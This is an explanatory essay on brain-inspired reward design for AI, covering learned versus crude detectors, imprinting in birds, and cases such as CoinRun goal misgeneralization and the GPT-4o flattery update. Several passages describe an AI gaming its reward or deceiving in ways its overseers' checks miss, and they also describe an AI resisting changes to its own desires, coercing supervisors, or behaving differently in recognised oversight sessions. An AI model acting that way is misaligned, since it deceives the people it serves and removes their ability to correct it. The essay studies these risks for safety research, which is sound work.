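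Using such a reading as reward is controversial. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about the dangers of AI, warn that training an AI on readings of its thoughts teaches it to think in ways the readings miss. Byrnes agrees that this is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. But his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a brain-like design avoids the most obvious form of the problem, because it stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In a simplified version, the desire for a plan is a weighted sum of the beliefs active when the agent considers it:

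desire = Σ *v*ᵢ · *b*ᵢ.

Reward changes the weights *v*ᵢ but not the beliefs *b*ᵢ, as in his answer to the problem of the misread report card. The interpretability tool reads the beliefs. If it detects that somebody is unhappy, the resulting negative reward makes the agent dislike the plan that led there, but doesn't directly change how the agent represents unhappiness.

Byrnes later added that this was too simple. An agent may already have two ways to deceive someone, only one of which the tool detects. If it happens to try the other, it avoids the penalty and becomes more likely to use that method again. The separation therefore keeps reward from directly creating an undetectable form of deception, but reward can still favour one that already exists. Readers of the post suggested making ordinary networks safer by letting this kind of reward change only the weights responsible for desires.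 It isn't clear that ordinary networks have such weights, or that engineers could create them without making the network less capable.

The second ingredient is a way to make the agent use its emotion concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Otherwise it might understand distress but never consider whether the person in front of it is distressed. The only plausible method Byrnes can think of is to copy the brain's. Detectors of faces and speech would direct the agent's attention to a person and then to that person's feelings, and attending to people would itself bring a little reward. Programmers could build these detectors with ordinary machine learning, and he is sure that adequate speech detectors already exist. He would tune them to people, not animals, expecting the agent to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

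An engineer's detector could therefore be much more accurate than the ones in a newborn's brainstem. But the mathematics of learning from wrong labels suggests that accuracy matters less than whether the remaining mistakes have something in common. For example, an agent that learns about people from videos will see them almost entirely on screens. If its detector fires just as readily on a photograph, the labels won't distinguish people from pictures of people, although Byrnes doesn't want the agent to care about a photograph's welfare.

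The third ingredient is a circuit that turns these thoughts into reward, along with the experiences needed to train it. Videos can give the agent Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't thinking about the agent. For approval, Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation in which a person sets a problem, the agent solves it, and the person says "great!" Unlike parents, who he notes can't control whom their teenagers admire, the programmers could choose whose approval counts by using software that recognises particular people.

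But the programmers can't choose which of that person's preferences the agent will learn to satisfy, and it may learn to seem honest instead of being honest. Byrnes would therefore also like the agent's pride to come from something it already enjoys. He thinks his own pride in being honest and clear comes from his strong dislike of being confused. An agent with a strong reward for resolving confusion might come to admire people who do it well, and then take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Byrnes admits that this sounds like a crazy and convoluted way to make a machine honest, and that he would never have thought of it without the human example.

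Together, the three ingredients might look like this for Sympathy Reward:

```
# Written by programmers: person_detector(), the reward rule
# Found and labelled by programmers: emotion_probe()
# Learned: world_model() and the weights w

at each moment:
    r = world_model(senses)            # activity of learned representations
    d = person_detector(video, sound)  # crude detector: faces, speech, 0 to 1
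    p = squash(sum of w[i] * r[i])     # learned detector: thinking of a person

    if attending_to_senses:
        for each i:
            w[i] = w[i] + rate * (d - p) * r[i]

    if d is high:
        turn attention to the person's feelings

    e = emotion_probe(r)               # how the person feels, -1 to 1
    reward = other_drives + strength * p * e
```

The reward depends on the learned detector's output *p*, not directly on the crude detector's output *d*. When the agent reads a letter from a sick friend, nobody is in view, so *d* is 0. But *p* might be 0.8 and *e* might be −0.5, so with a strength of 1 the friend's illness lowers the agent's reward by 0.4.

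*Reward Function Design* uses spiders to explain why this matters. If only the sight of a spider produced negative reward, a person who saw one would feel better after closing their eyes. They might at first still fear nearby spiders they couldn't see, because the two situations are similar. With experience, though, the brain would learn to tell them apart, since only seeing the spider is ever unpleasant. The fear lasts only if the unseen spider also produces real negative reward, so the brain has to generalise from seen to unseen spiders before it computes the reward. Similarly, an agent that got reward only from people in view could learn not to care about anyone who had left the room.

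### Cannell's two routes

Cannell's proposal for AI safety also depends on proxy matching. He would train agents in a closed simulation, then retrain them in the real world. He wants them to value other people's empowerment, which roughly means people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may turn out to have. He expects such an agent to make people rich and immortal and leave their happiness up to them.

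Byrnes asked whether this still needed a crude detector, and Cannell agreed that it did. Byrnes then asked whether anyone could write code for the detector today, walk around town with it, and see what it outputs in different situations, and if not, what research would make this possible. He thought that until someone could answer these questions, arguing over whether the detector should indicate empowerment or happiness was beside the point.

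Cannell described two routes, which programmers could combine. One is to work out how the brain's system for empathy operates and copy it. He thinks the older parts of the brain produce and detect many signals, including facial expressions, gaze, tone of voice, mannerisms, blink rate and pupil size. These signals would let one person's inborn circuits communicate directly with another's, and help each person's cortex connect its model of other people to what they feel. He suggests that the system first evolved for use between close relatives, for example to help mothers work out what their infants need, and later extended to other people.

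The other route starts with an agent that has already learned to understand other agents. Programmers would use interpretability methods to find the circuits that represent other agents and what they value, then extract those circuits and use them as the detector in the next agent.

Asked whether anyone could write the code today, Cannell said that neuroscientists might already be doing some of the work, although he hadn't looked into it extensively. He said they could scan the brains of people reading or imagining emotional scenes, and that others were studying empathy in rats. He cited two reviews of brain imaging, but one stresses how hard it is to separate the many things that change in the brain during an emotion, and the other says that many attempts to locate the basic emotions have failed. Byrnes replied that he and Cannell seemed to mostly agree.

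This answers Byrnes's question about research but not his question about code. A program that detects smiles and warm voices would be a start, but it would only indicate that somebody appears pleased. To connect that signal to the person's real wellbeing, the agent would need situations in which appearance and wellbeing usually go together, and a world model that can represent the difference. Another idea from Cannell might help. People don't seem to be born understanding death, but they come to fear it once they learn they are mortal, because it would end their ability to do anything. An agent that valued its own options could learn the same fear, and it could learn that others fear death too by imagining itself in their place. This resembles Byrnes's use of a person's own feelings as labels, and both proposals still need something that makes the agent care about the result.

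Extracting a detector from an earlier agent would get around the lack of handwritten code, but the earlier agent would first have to acquire the relevant understanding. It might do so through ordinary prediction, since an agent can learn a lot about what people value without caring about it. If the programmers copied everything from the camera input to the final output, they wouldn't need to know how the second agent arranges its concepts for the detector to work. However, the second agent could inherit the first one's mistakes. According to Xue and colleagues' theory, this is likely if the two agents have similar designs and training, and therefore similar representations. The second agent would be more likely to outgrow the mistakes if it used different inputs or had a different design.

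### When to stop training the detector

In the pseudocode, the learned detector trains for as long as the agent runs, whereas training stops after three hours in Byrnes's gosling. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) explains why he is unhappy with both choices for a powerful agent.

Suppose an agent's crude detector of approval responds to smiles and friendly voices. While the agent can do little more than talk to people, these are reasonable signs of approval. Later it learns to make realistic videos, and a video of a smiling person sets off the crude detector just as well. If the learned detector is still training, it will learn to count such videos as approval, because training makes it agree with the crude detector. The agent may then prefer making videos to pleasing anyone. It could also coerce real people, as in one of Byrnes's examples, where an agent kidnaps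 its supervisors' families to get better feedback.

If training stops before the agent can do these things, the fake smiles can't retrain the detector. But the detector's existing mistakes will remain, and the world model it reads will keep changing. Byrnes describes concepts like "human flourishing" as loose bundles of associations that shift as the agent learns. A person who meets an unfamiliar case can think about it from several angles and notice how each one feels. An agent with only a fixed label for flourishing has no such reactions to consult, so it might form an arbitrary preference or none.

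A reader raised a similar objection to the gosling sketch. In the few hours before its training stops, the MOMMY circuit can't learn much about the mother's voice or smell, though knowing these would help the bird find her later. People also continue to love those close to them as they age and change. The reader's main argument was that the learned representations may change, so a frozen detector would gradually become less accurate. This would matter most in an AI that was learning quickly.

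Byrnes replied that he had been speculating about geese, and that human bonds might work quite differently. He also thought the representations might be stable enough, since new learning overwrites old learning less in brains than in artificial networks. If they did change a lot, he doubted that the brain could solve the problem directly, because after the sensitive period it has no independent signal to check the detector against. He considered a rule under which the detector would train itself to be 100% confident whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was seeing the mother. This might keep it responding to her, or gradually lead it to respond to meaningless patterns.

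A small calculation shows how both could happen. Suppose the detector's output for the mother starts at 1, and changes in the world model lower it by 4% between one sighting and the next. At each sighting the output is 0.96, so the rule restores it to 1, and the detector can keep recognizing her indefinitely. If the changes lower it by 10%, the output is 0.90 at the next sighting and the rule does nothing, so after ten such drops the output is about 0.35. The rule also makes mistakes permanent, because if a stranger scores 0.96 once, the rule raises the stranger's output to 1. The method therefore works only if the world model changes slowly and nothing else closely resembles the target.

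Byrnes also suggested that the gosling's mechanism might stop working as the bird grows up and another might take over, such as a liking for geese it knows well. An agent could likewise have several detectors that operate at different stages, but the programmers would have to make sure each one passed on the right target.

Another possibility is to keep training the detector, but only at certain times. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his wife a bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would find out and he would never see the aliens. On his account, the thought of their suffering is unpleasant because his learned detector responds to it. The detector trains only when people are present, so years of thinking about absent people don't train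 it to stop responding to them.

Training only when people are present, if taken literally, would leave out the negative examples that the gosling's circuit also needed. The pseudocode therefore trains the detector whenever the agent is attending to its senses, so a teapot in view serves as a negative example. Thinking about an absent friend still doesn't change the weights. This solves the problem of absent people but not the problem of fake smiles, because the agent sees those.

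Restricted training can also keep a detector from correcting its mistakes. If the mere idea of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm the detector's prediction, and thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct it. Byrnes connects this with phobias, which can take carefully planned exposure to treat. An agent with a similar fault might keep disliking a harmless person however well that person behaved.

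Engineers often stop training early so that a network doesn't learn the noise in its data. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough here, because stopping early works only if the agent learns the intended target before the detector's mistakes. Some wrong targets may be as simple as the right one, and an agent could learn them from the start.

The programmers may not have the final decision about what an agent wants, because a capable agent could keep its own desires from changing. It could avoid certain experiences, as people avoid cigarettes so that they don't become addicted, or it could edit its own learning rate. This would be good if its desires were already good, but otherwise it would keep the programmers from correcting them.

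One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that a compromise might not work, because an agent could have both problems at once. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says that if he had to choose, he would mostly keep the training going, since human desires also keep changing throughout life. He would try to reduce the danger by having the agent read, think and talk to people before it took any action that changed the world much, and he hopes that a well-meaning agent would try to protect its own values. He concedes that philosophical reflection alone could greatly change the agent's concepts.

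In chicks, learning slows down but can start again under particular conditions, which suggests another design. Programmers could train the detector only in sessions with people whose real reactions they had checked by other means. The detector could then keep up with changes in the agent's world model without learning from situations the agent had arranged for itself. But a capable agent might recognise these sessions and behave differently in them, and the checks would have to remain reliable as the agent became better at influencing people.

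### Whether language models need a crude detector

All this assumes an agent that builds its concepts from unlabelled experience. A language model learns from text in which people name and discuss their feelings, so a programmer can refer to a user's disappointment by writing "the user is disappointed". As a reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) points out, developers already write down how a model should behave, as Anthropic has done in its constitution for Claude, and have another language model turn that description into a training signal.

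The second model then does the job of the crude detector, and it is far more discerning than a circuit that responds to dark blobs on a bright oval. It can distinguish sarcasm from praise and assess whether a comforting answer is true. But it can still make consistent mistakes, such as rating confident answers too highly, and the model in training could learn them. OpenAI's experiments with weak teachers give reason for caution, because student models recovered much less of their potential when the task was to predict people's preferences.

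Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they are trained to imitate what people write. But he expects the most powerful future systems to be reinforcement learning agents that don't imitate human data at all. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives some of his reasons. The human brain is the only known example of what he calls general intelligence, and he considers it a reinforcement learner. He wrote that language models couldn't found and run companies as people can. A person can learn to drive in about a week with little instruction, whereas teaching an AI took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver, also expect the field to return to such agents.

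Readers objected to the driving example because a new driver has already spent more than a dozen years seeing cars and moving around in the world, with vision and movement shaped by evolution. Engineers have also spent a century adapting roads, signs and vehicles to human abilities. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the brain's learning method than it seems. The argument about companies has also become weaker, because language-model agents can now carry out much longer and harder tasks than they could when Byrnes wrote it.

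Two of his other reasons apply even if language models remain in use. In the discussion of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he predicts that reinforcement learning will influence language models more over time, and imitation less. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are aggressive and willing to bend rules, because AIs will have to get things done while others try to manipulate them. If he is right, a model could still understand kindness very well while reward gradually changed what it did with that understanding.

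The reader he was answering thinks much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning rather than inborn drives. People had the same social instincts for thousands of years and saw slaves suffer every day, yet hardly anybody objected to slavery before the 18th century. Claude can already reason carefully about unfamiliar moral cases, and the reader would rather be ruled by a being with its morals than by a randomly chosen human. On this view, the task is to make a model care about the moral ideas it has learned from text, and copying human instincts is only part of that.

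Byrnes answered that people take up their culture because inborn drives make them want to, especially when people they admire are involved. Movements for compassion and hostile movements both build on feelings people already have. His argument explains why a human without those drives might know a moral code and ignore it. It is less convincing for a language model, which absorbs human habits of speech and judgment through imitation whether or not it has any drive to do so.

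*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* goes further and suggests that learning to simulate people may also supply most of the motivation. People constantly imagine how others will react, and they often enjoy doing what others would like, even with strangers. An AI has to simulate people well to follow their instructions, so it might develop a similar tendency. But understanding what people want also helps in manipulating them. The spider example suggests that reinforcement learning would gradually remove any kindness that arose only because another person's feelings resemble one's own, unless the other person's feelings also produced reward.

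Whether AIs need human-like drives is disputed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives can be quite alien as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. A firm refusal to seize power might then be enough, even without sympathy. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals could still look for a plan that its refusal doesn't quite cover. Byrnes hopes that pride and sympathy would make an agent reject such plans too, but his doubts about balancing the two rewards also apply here.

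*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, predicts that some of the most useful ideas for AI safety will come from studying how the brain's innate circuits train the rest of it. Other researchers are working on ways to guide training from inside the network without copying the brain. Goodfire's *Intentional Design*, for example, proposes steering a model while it trains instead of waiting to test the result.

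A crude detector of faces or voices would add little for concepts that a language model has learned from text, because a capable judge can already identify those concepts from descriptions in words. The judge's errors still matter, and programmers still have to decide when to stop training on its labels. An agent that kept learning for years after its initial training might also form concepts that no text had named. Programmers would then have to find those concepts inside the network or build a detector for something that tends to accompany them.

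## Wrong targets, observed and predicted

A learned detector can end up with a wrong target because the crude detector responds to too many things, the learner grows up somewhere unusual, or the wrong representation is easier to learn than the right one. Birds, people and AI systems have all made such mistakes, often for more than one reason.

### Birds that court the wrong species

Hand-raised cranes sometimes court people. Walnut, a white-naped crane, hatched in 1981 and grew up in human care, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Walnut, National Zoo Crane Known for Her Crush on Her Keeper, Dies*. She attacked potential male mates and instead regarded her keeper as her mate for nearly 20 years, as Khalil reports in *The crane attacked potential mates. But then she fell for her keeper*.

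Breeders of endangered cranes try to prevent this by controlling what the chicks see. At a research centre in Maryland, US Geological Survey staff put on a crane costume before handling a whooping crane chick, from the moment it could see out of its egg. A hood hid the handler's face, and a puppet head stood in for the parent. *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes* adds that nobody may talk in the rearing area and that the chicks see people without costumes only during stressful activities. This gives the chicks few chances to imprint on humans and pairs the sight of humans with stress.

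People in crane costumes can't do everything a parent crane does. Captive-reared whooping cranes have had little success breeding, and one hypothesis is that captivity doesn't prepare them to be parents. *Effects of rearing environment on behavior of captive-reared whooping cranes* reports that costume-reared chicks moved around less than chicks reared by adult cranes. John French, who led the USGS project, told Live Science's *Birds of a Feather* that his team couldn't point to any single thing the costume-reared birds did wrong. He thought real parents gave chicks dozens of learning opportunities that people couldn't provide.

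Foster parents of another species can cause the same problem as human ones. Between 1975 and 1988, biologists in Idaho placed nearly 300 whooping crane eggs in the nests of sandhill cranes. The surviving chicks learned to migrate with their foster parents but never paired with one another. One paired with a sandhill crane and produced a hybrid.

Klaus Immelmann's experiments with finches, which began in the 1960s, isolated the effect more cleanly. He had Bengalese finches rear male zebra finches. As adults, most of these males courted Bengalese females when given a choice, and some still did so after years of living and breeding with zebra finches. Males with one foster parent of each species mostly preferred zebra finches. This might reflect an inborn bias towards their own kind, but it could also come from the parents' behaviour, since Carel ten Cate later found that zebra finch parents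 interact with the young more than Bengalese parents do.

Birds learn what a mate looks like later than they learn to follow a mother, and the two kinds of learning may use different circuits. In nature, the adult that feeds a young bird almost always belongs to the right species, so feeding is a good enough cue, though a crude one. The cue led to an error here because the environment was unusual.

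### Siblings, puppies and dolls

In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together from early childhood lose sexual interest in each other. Genes can't specify who a person's siblings are, but years of sharing a home are a good cue. If he was right, unrelated children who grow up together should also lose sexual interest in each other.

Israeli kibbutzim, or communal farms, offered a test because children of about the same age used to live together in children's houses. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

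The number is weaker evidence than it seems, because we don't know how many such marriages to expect without an aversion. The groups were small, young people met others during military service, and women often marry men a few years older. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way and reported in 2009 that attraction to peers was common and aversion rare. They thought the closeness of the group had discouraged relationships. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found in 2012 that people who had lived with a peer for longer felt more aversion to sex with that peer, as Westermarck would predict.

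Arthur Wolf's research in Taiwan includes the missing comparison. Some families there adopted a baby girl and later married her to their son. These marriages produced fewer children and more divorces than marriages between people who met as adults, especially if the girl had arrived very young. Resentment of the arrangement could explain part of this, but it doesn't easily explain why her age at adoption mattered. Westermarck's effect is therefore probably real, though weaker than Shepher's figures suggest. The cue works well in ordinary families but failed here because the environment was unusual, as it was for the cranes.

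Puppies and dolls illustrate how a crude detector can respond to the wrong targets. In 1943 Lorenz suggested that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after an infant. Puppies and many dolls share these features. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested Lorenz's idea in 2009 by altering photographs of babies. In 16 women without children, faces with exaggerated infant features produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward.

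Adults know that a doll isn't a baby, so their learned concept is accurate. They find the doll appealing anyway, probably because the crude detector still contributes to reward directly. Caring for a puppy would be a mistake from the standpoint of evolution, which favours care for relatives, but it may not be a mistake otherwise, since a puppy does need looking after.

### Mistakes in AI systems

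In a similar AI failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with reward during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran to the far right anyway.

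The reward signal had been correct, so a bad detector wasn't the cause. The coin had always been at the end of the level during training, and running right was probably easier to learn than reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels, the mistake became much less common. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent generally chose the gem. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well, so colour must have been easier to learn.

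Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a social version in the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though this reduced its reward. The cause was again the training environment, in which good and bad guides had never appeared together.

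A bad detector was the main cause in a case that affected millions of people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with some users, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

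The ratings measured whether people liked an answer, and people often like agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had already found in 2023 that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes choose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. These AI systems learned from signals with the same weakness as the crude detector Byrnes proposes, because a signal can't separate two things that always earn the same score. But none of the systems had a crude detector training a separate learned one.

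### Who gets left out, and what gets included

Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) applies similar reasoning to sympathy. A false negative is a person whose suffering produces no sympathy, such as a slave whose owner is indifferent. A false positive is something that receives sympathy without needing it, such as a teddy bear. Errors are judged against what the designer hoped for, so people who disagree about whether insects need sympathy will also disagree about which reactions to insects are errors.

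Byrnes lists five ways for sympathy to fail. An observer may not think about the sufferer at all, or may think about them without seeing them as a person, perhaps by focusing on a deformity instead of the face. The observer may see them as an enemy, in which case their suffering feels good to the observer. Byrnes thinks the observer's own arousal multiplies the reaction, so someone who seems unimportant gets less sympathy. Finally, the observer may wrongly believe that the other person is fine.

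Sympathy gives people a motive to make these mistakes. A friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, and we can end that feeling by helping or by thinking about something else. Take the agent whose reward falls by 0.4 when it reads that a friend is ill. If it cures the friend through an action that lowers its reward by 0.3, it ends up at −0.3. If it thinks about something else, which doesn't lower its reward, it ends up at 0, so it will learn to avoid thinking about the friend's illness.

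Stronger sympathy wouldn't fix this. Suppose looking away now leaves the agent at −0.35, perhaps because it feels less proud of itself. Helping is then the better choice if it removes all of the distress. But if it removes only half, helping leaves the agent at −0.5, and doubling the strength of sympathy lowers that to −0.7, while looking away stays at −0.35. Byrnes makes the same point with a park visitor who might pick up one piece of litter but would walk away from a dumpster's worth.

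Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to suffering friends. He suggests that people do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and because anxiety pulls their attention back, and that love and a general interest in others also help. The person detector in his design would stop an artificial agent from ignoring a patient in the same room, but the agent could still arrange never to enter the room.

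False positives can also have serious consequences. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA in 2022 because he believed it was sentient. LaMDA had no face or voice, so a simple face or voice detector could not have caused his reaction directly. Its fluent conversation must have activated concepts that Lemoine had learned from people.

Photographs are an easier case, because experience normally corrects the error. Byrnes thinks that someone who had never seen a realistic image would find a photograph uncanny and half alive. A child in our culture sees thousands of pictures without any other sign that a person is there, so the reaction fades. He compares this to exposure therapy for a fear of heights.

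Byrnes uses this idea to speculate about ancient Mesopotamia, drawing on the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Priests there fed and dressed statues of gods and took them to visit other statues. Byrnes suggests that realistic images may have seemed alive to adults until sometime between about 1300 and 800 BC, when bigger cities and the spread of writing made images so common that people got used to them. The evidence for this is thin. Babylonian temples kept feeding and clothing their statues for centuries afterwards, and many Hindu temples do so today, in cities full of pictures. Byrnes allows that a culture could preserve the reaction by showing sacred images only in special settings. But people may also care for a statue because of what they believe about the god, even if the statue doesn't look alive to them.

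The reaction to photographs can fade only if photographs sometimes appear without the teaching signal. People probably correct the mistake because a picture doesn't move, speak or respond. A realistic artificial person on a video call does move, speak and respond.

One of Byrnes's readers raised a different worry, that an AI might understand human approval without caring about it, or care only about the approval of other AIs. People can likewise tell that birds have preferences, but they don't seek birds' approval. People are also selective about which humans' approval they want. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds tend to copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

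He replied that the answer depends on details nobody has worked out, since programmers could set parts of an AI's reward system that have no equivalent in a brain. In his own model, they would need to control how important each person seems to the AI. If importance depended on how exciting or surprising someone was, a much faster and more capable AI might come to find people dull. Programmers could keep the importance of humans fixed at a high level, but the AI might then give the same importance to other AIs with human voices and faces.

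### Seeming honest and being honest

Suppose designers want an agent to value honesty, and an admired supervisor called Hugh rewards the agent with approval. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues that the agent would probably first learn to value coming across as honest. A system that learns by prediction needs to know how Hugh will react, and his immediate reaction depends on how the agent seems to him. Hugh also sometimes approves for reasons other than honesty, so the common element in every case is that he expresses approval.

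Suppose Hugh judges 100 answers and approves of whatever seems honest. Of the answers, 70 are honest and seem honest, 10 are dishonest and seem dishonest, 10 are honest but sound evasive, and 10 are dishonest but convincing. "Seems honest" predicts his reaction to all 100 answers, while "is honest" predicts it for only 80. On the 20 answers where the two concepts differ, the wrong concept predicts his reaction every time.

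Checking the facts helps less than one might expect. If Hugh checks a random fraction *q* of the answers before reacting, then out of 100 answers,

"seems honest" is right 100 − 20*q* times, and "is honest" is right 80 + 20*q* times.

Honesty becomes the better predictor of the labels only when Hugh checks more than half of the answers. A better method is to train the detector only on the answers he has checked. Honesty then predicts the labels perfectly however few he checks, though the agent will learn slowly from only a few. But if the agent can tell which answers Hugh is able to check, "honest when Hugh can check" predicts the labels just as well.

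Because the agent may learn the wrong concept first, Byrnes would rather have its pride in honesty grow out of a dislike of confusion.

Even pride might depend on the possibility of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. He imagines a pessimist objecting that a far more capable agent would think of undetectable lies, and so would no longer picture being caught. An optimist replies that Byrnes also dislikes being caught in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He seems to care more about being an honest person than about other people's reactions.

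The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable because Lee's government detained opponents without trial. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of minds. Byrnes's introspection is weak evidence for this conclusion, because he has never been in a position where exposure was impossible.

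### Can the mechanism aim at social status?

All these errors involve a target that is fairly close to something people can see or hear. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution also hit a much more abstract target, social status. People spend decades pursuing prestige through careers that would have meant nothing to their ancestors. The signs of status vary between cultures and keep changing, so no list of sights and sounds could define it. People even seek a good reputation on internet forums where nobody sees a face.

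The essay contrasts this with male sexual preferences. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive, which suggests that evolution made him like certain features rather than want children. Status seems different because people recognise it in new forms and plan for it. The author later called the original post badly written and narrowed its claim. Evolution didn't make humans pursue the spread of their genes, but the example of status suggests that it can sometimes make them pursue an abstract concept through long-term planning.

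Byrnes agrees about the behaviour but doesn't think it requires a concept of status. He thinks that genes can make it rewarding to believe that other people like us, which requires only emotions, attention and people. The reward begins with meetings in person and extends to similar situations, such as online praise. For example, Bob might want to sit with the popular children at lunch, and dream at dinner of becoming a film star. An observer would call both desires status-seeking, but Bob needn't have any concept that connects them. Byrnes attributes credit-seeking and following social norms to the same reward, rather than treating them as strategies for gaining status.

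The essay's author suspects that the planning does use a single learned concept, because people pursue prestige so consistently in such different forms. A reader of Byrnes's work attributes a third view to Cannell, that status is a stand-in for empowerment and so would need no drive of its own.

The author admits that there is also a risk of defining status by whatever people turn out to pursue. A reviewer of the essay said that learning that grooming marks status in some primates hadn't made him want to be groomed. Humans pursue the human kind of status, and we may have shaped that concept to fit our behaviour. Another reader pointed out that the essay mainly demonstrates the use of a world model and long-term planning, which are common in human motivation. A unified purpose that matches an independently defined target is much rarer.

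Situations in which approval doesn't bring status could help to show which of the two motivates people. People sometimes stand up for a principle although they expect everyone to despise them for it, and Byrnes expects that many might become attached to flattering digital companions that can't raise their standing with anybody. Both cases fit a reward for real or imagined approval better than a drive for status, but people could have both.

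If Byrnes is right, a designer can give an agent an abstract goal when some detectable event regularly accompanies it, as pleased faces accompany being liked. The agent may then pursue the goal it learns very capably in new settings. But that goal will be whatever the event actually tracked, which may not match the ordinary meaning of the goal's name.

### A detector of smiles and warm voices

Suppose programmers want an agent to learn the concept "this person approves of me", and they give it a crude detector that fires at smiles and warm voices. The agent trains on 100 encounters in which it helps somebody with a task. In 60 of them, the agent does good work and has just complimented the person, who approves, smiles and thanks it politely. In the other 40, none of this happens. A learned detector could respond to any one of these and match the labels perfectly.

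Flattery complicates the choice of target, because a user who enjoys a compliment may sincerely approve of the agent. The programmers presumably want informed approval, meaning approval the user would still give if they knew the facts.

Another 40 encounters, 10 each of four kinds, separate the possibilities. In the first kind, a person smiles out of politeness but thinks the work is poor. In the second, the agent sees a photograph of someone smiling, but nobody is there. In the third, a user beams at a compliment and hasn't noticed that the work is bad. In the fourth, a gruff person approves without smiling or saying anything warm. The table shows how many of the 140 encounters each candidate matches the label in. The checked labels come from private ratings by people who have been shown any mistakes in the work.

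| What the learned detector responds to | Encounter that separates it from informed approval | Matches smile detector | Matches checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed approval | (intended target) | 100 | 140 |
| Politeness | A polite person who dislikes the work | 120 | 120 |
| A smiling face, real or pictured | A photograph with nobody there | 140 | 100 |
| A flattered user | A compliment after bad work | 120 | 120 |

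Without checked labels, the 40 extra encounters make the result worse. Informed approval was tied for first place after the original 100 encounters but comes last after 140, because the smile detector mislabels every new case. Varied experience helps only if its labels come from something more reliable than the crude detector.

### How well the remedies work

As in the cat example, extra detectors help if their errors differ and all of them must agree. A detector of whether somebody is responding to the agent would rule out photographs. Cannell's involuntary signals, such as blink rate and pupil size, might expose a polite smile. But a flattered user is truly pleased, so all signals of present feeling would make the same error. The programmers would need a later signal, such as whether the person still uses the work after a month. How the signals are combined also matters. OpenAI's new signal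 apparently weakened a better one, which can happen when a system adds scores, because a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another.

The most direct remedy is to add training cases that separate rival concepts, and CoinRun suggests that a small number can have a large effect. Suppose the programmers list ten outward signs that usually accompany approval, and the learner considers only rules in which approval and each sign can count in favour but never against. In principle, they then need only two kinds of case, one with approval and none of the signs, and one with all ten signs and no approval. Adding signs can't turn a yes into a no, so a rule that gives yes for the first kind gives yes whenever there is approval. Removing signs can't turn a no into a yes, so a rule that also gives no for the second kind gives no whenever approval is absent, which leaves approval itself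 as the only possible rule.

Real training is much harder than this. The programmers have to know when approval is absent, and they can't vary a sign that hasn't occurred to them. If everyone in the training cases works for the same company, the agent may learn to value the approval of that company's employees. A capable agent might also notice that the separating cases are artificial and learn a different rule for them.

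Breeders can keep a wrong target away from the learner, as they do by wearing crane costumes, or show it with the correct label, as they do by letting chicks see undisguised people only in stressful situations. Hiding the wrong target is simpler, but an agent that never sees a photograph in training has no reason to distinguish photographs from people later. A released crane can live mostly among cranes, but a widely used AI system will encounter nearly everything its designers kept from it, so showing it the likely wrong targets with correct labels seems safer.

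Programmers can also inspect what the agent has learned. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in a maze. They found 11 channels, or groups of related units, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing the activity in those channels. They also found that the network pursued several goals depending on the situation, so finding one didn't fully explain its behaviour.

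In a more demanding test in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit known errors in the models that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find.

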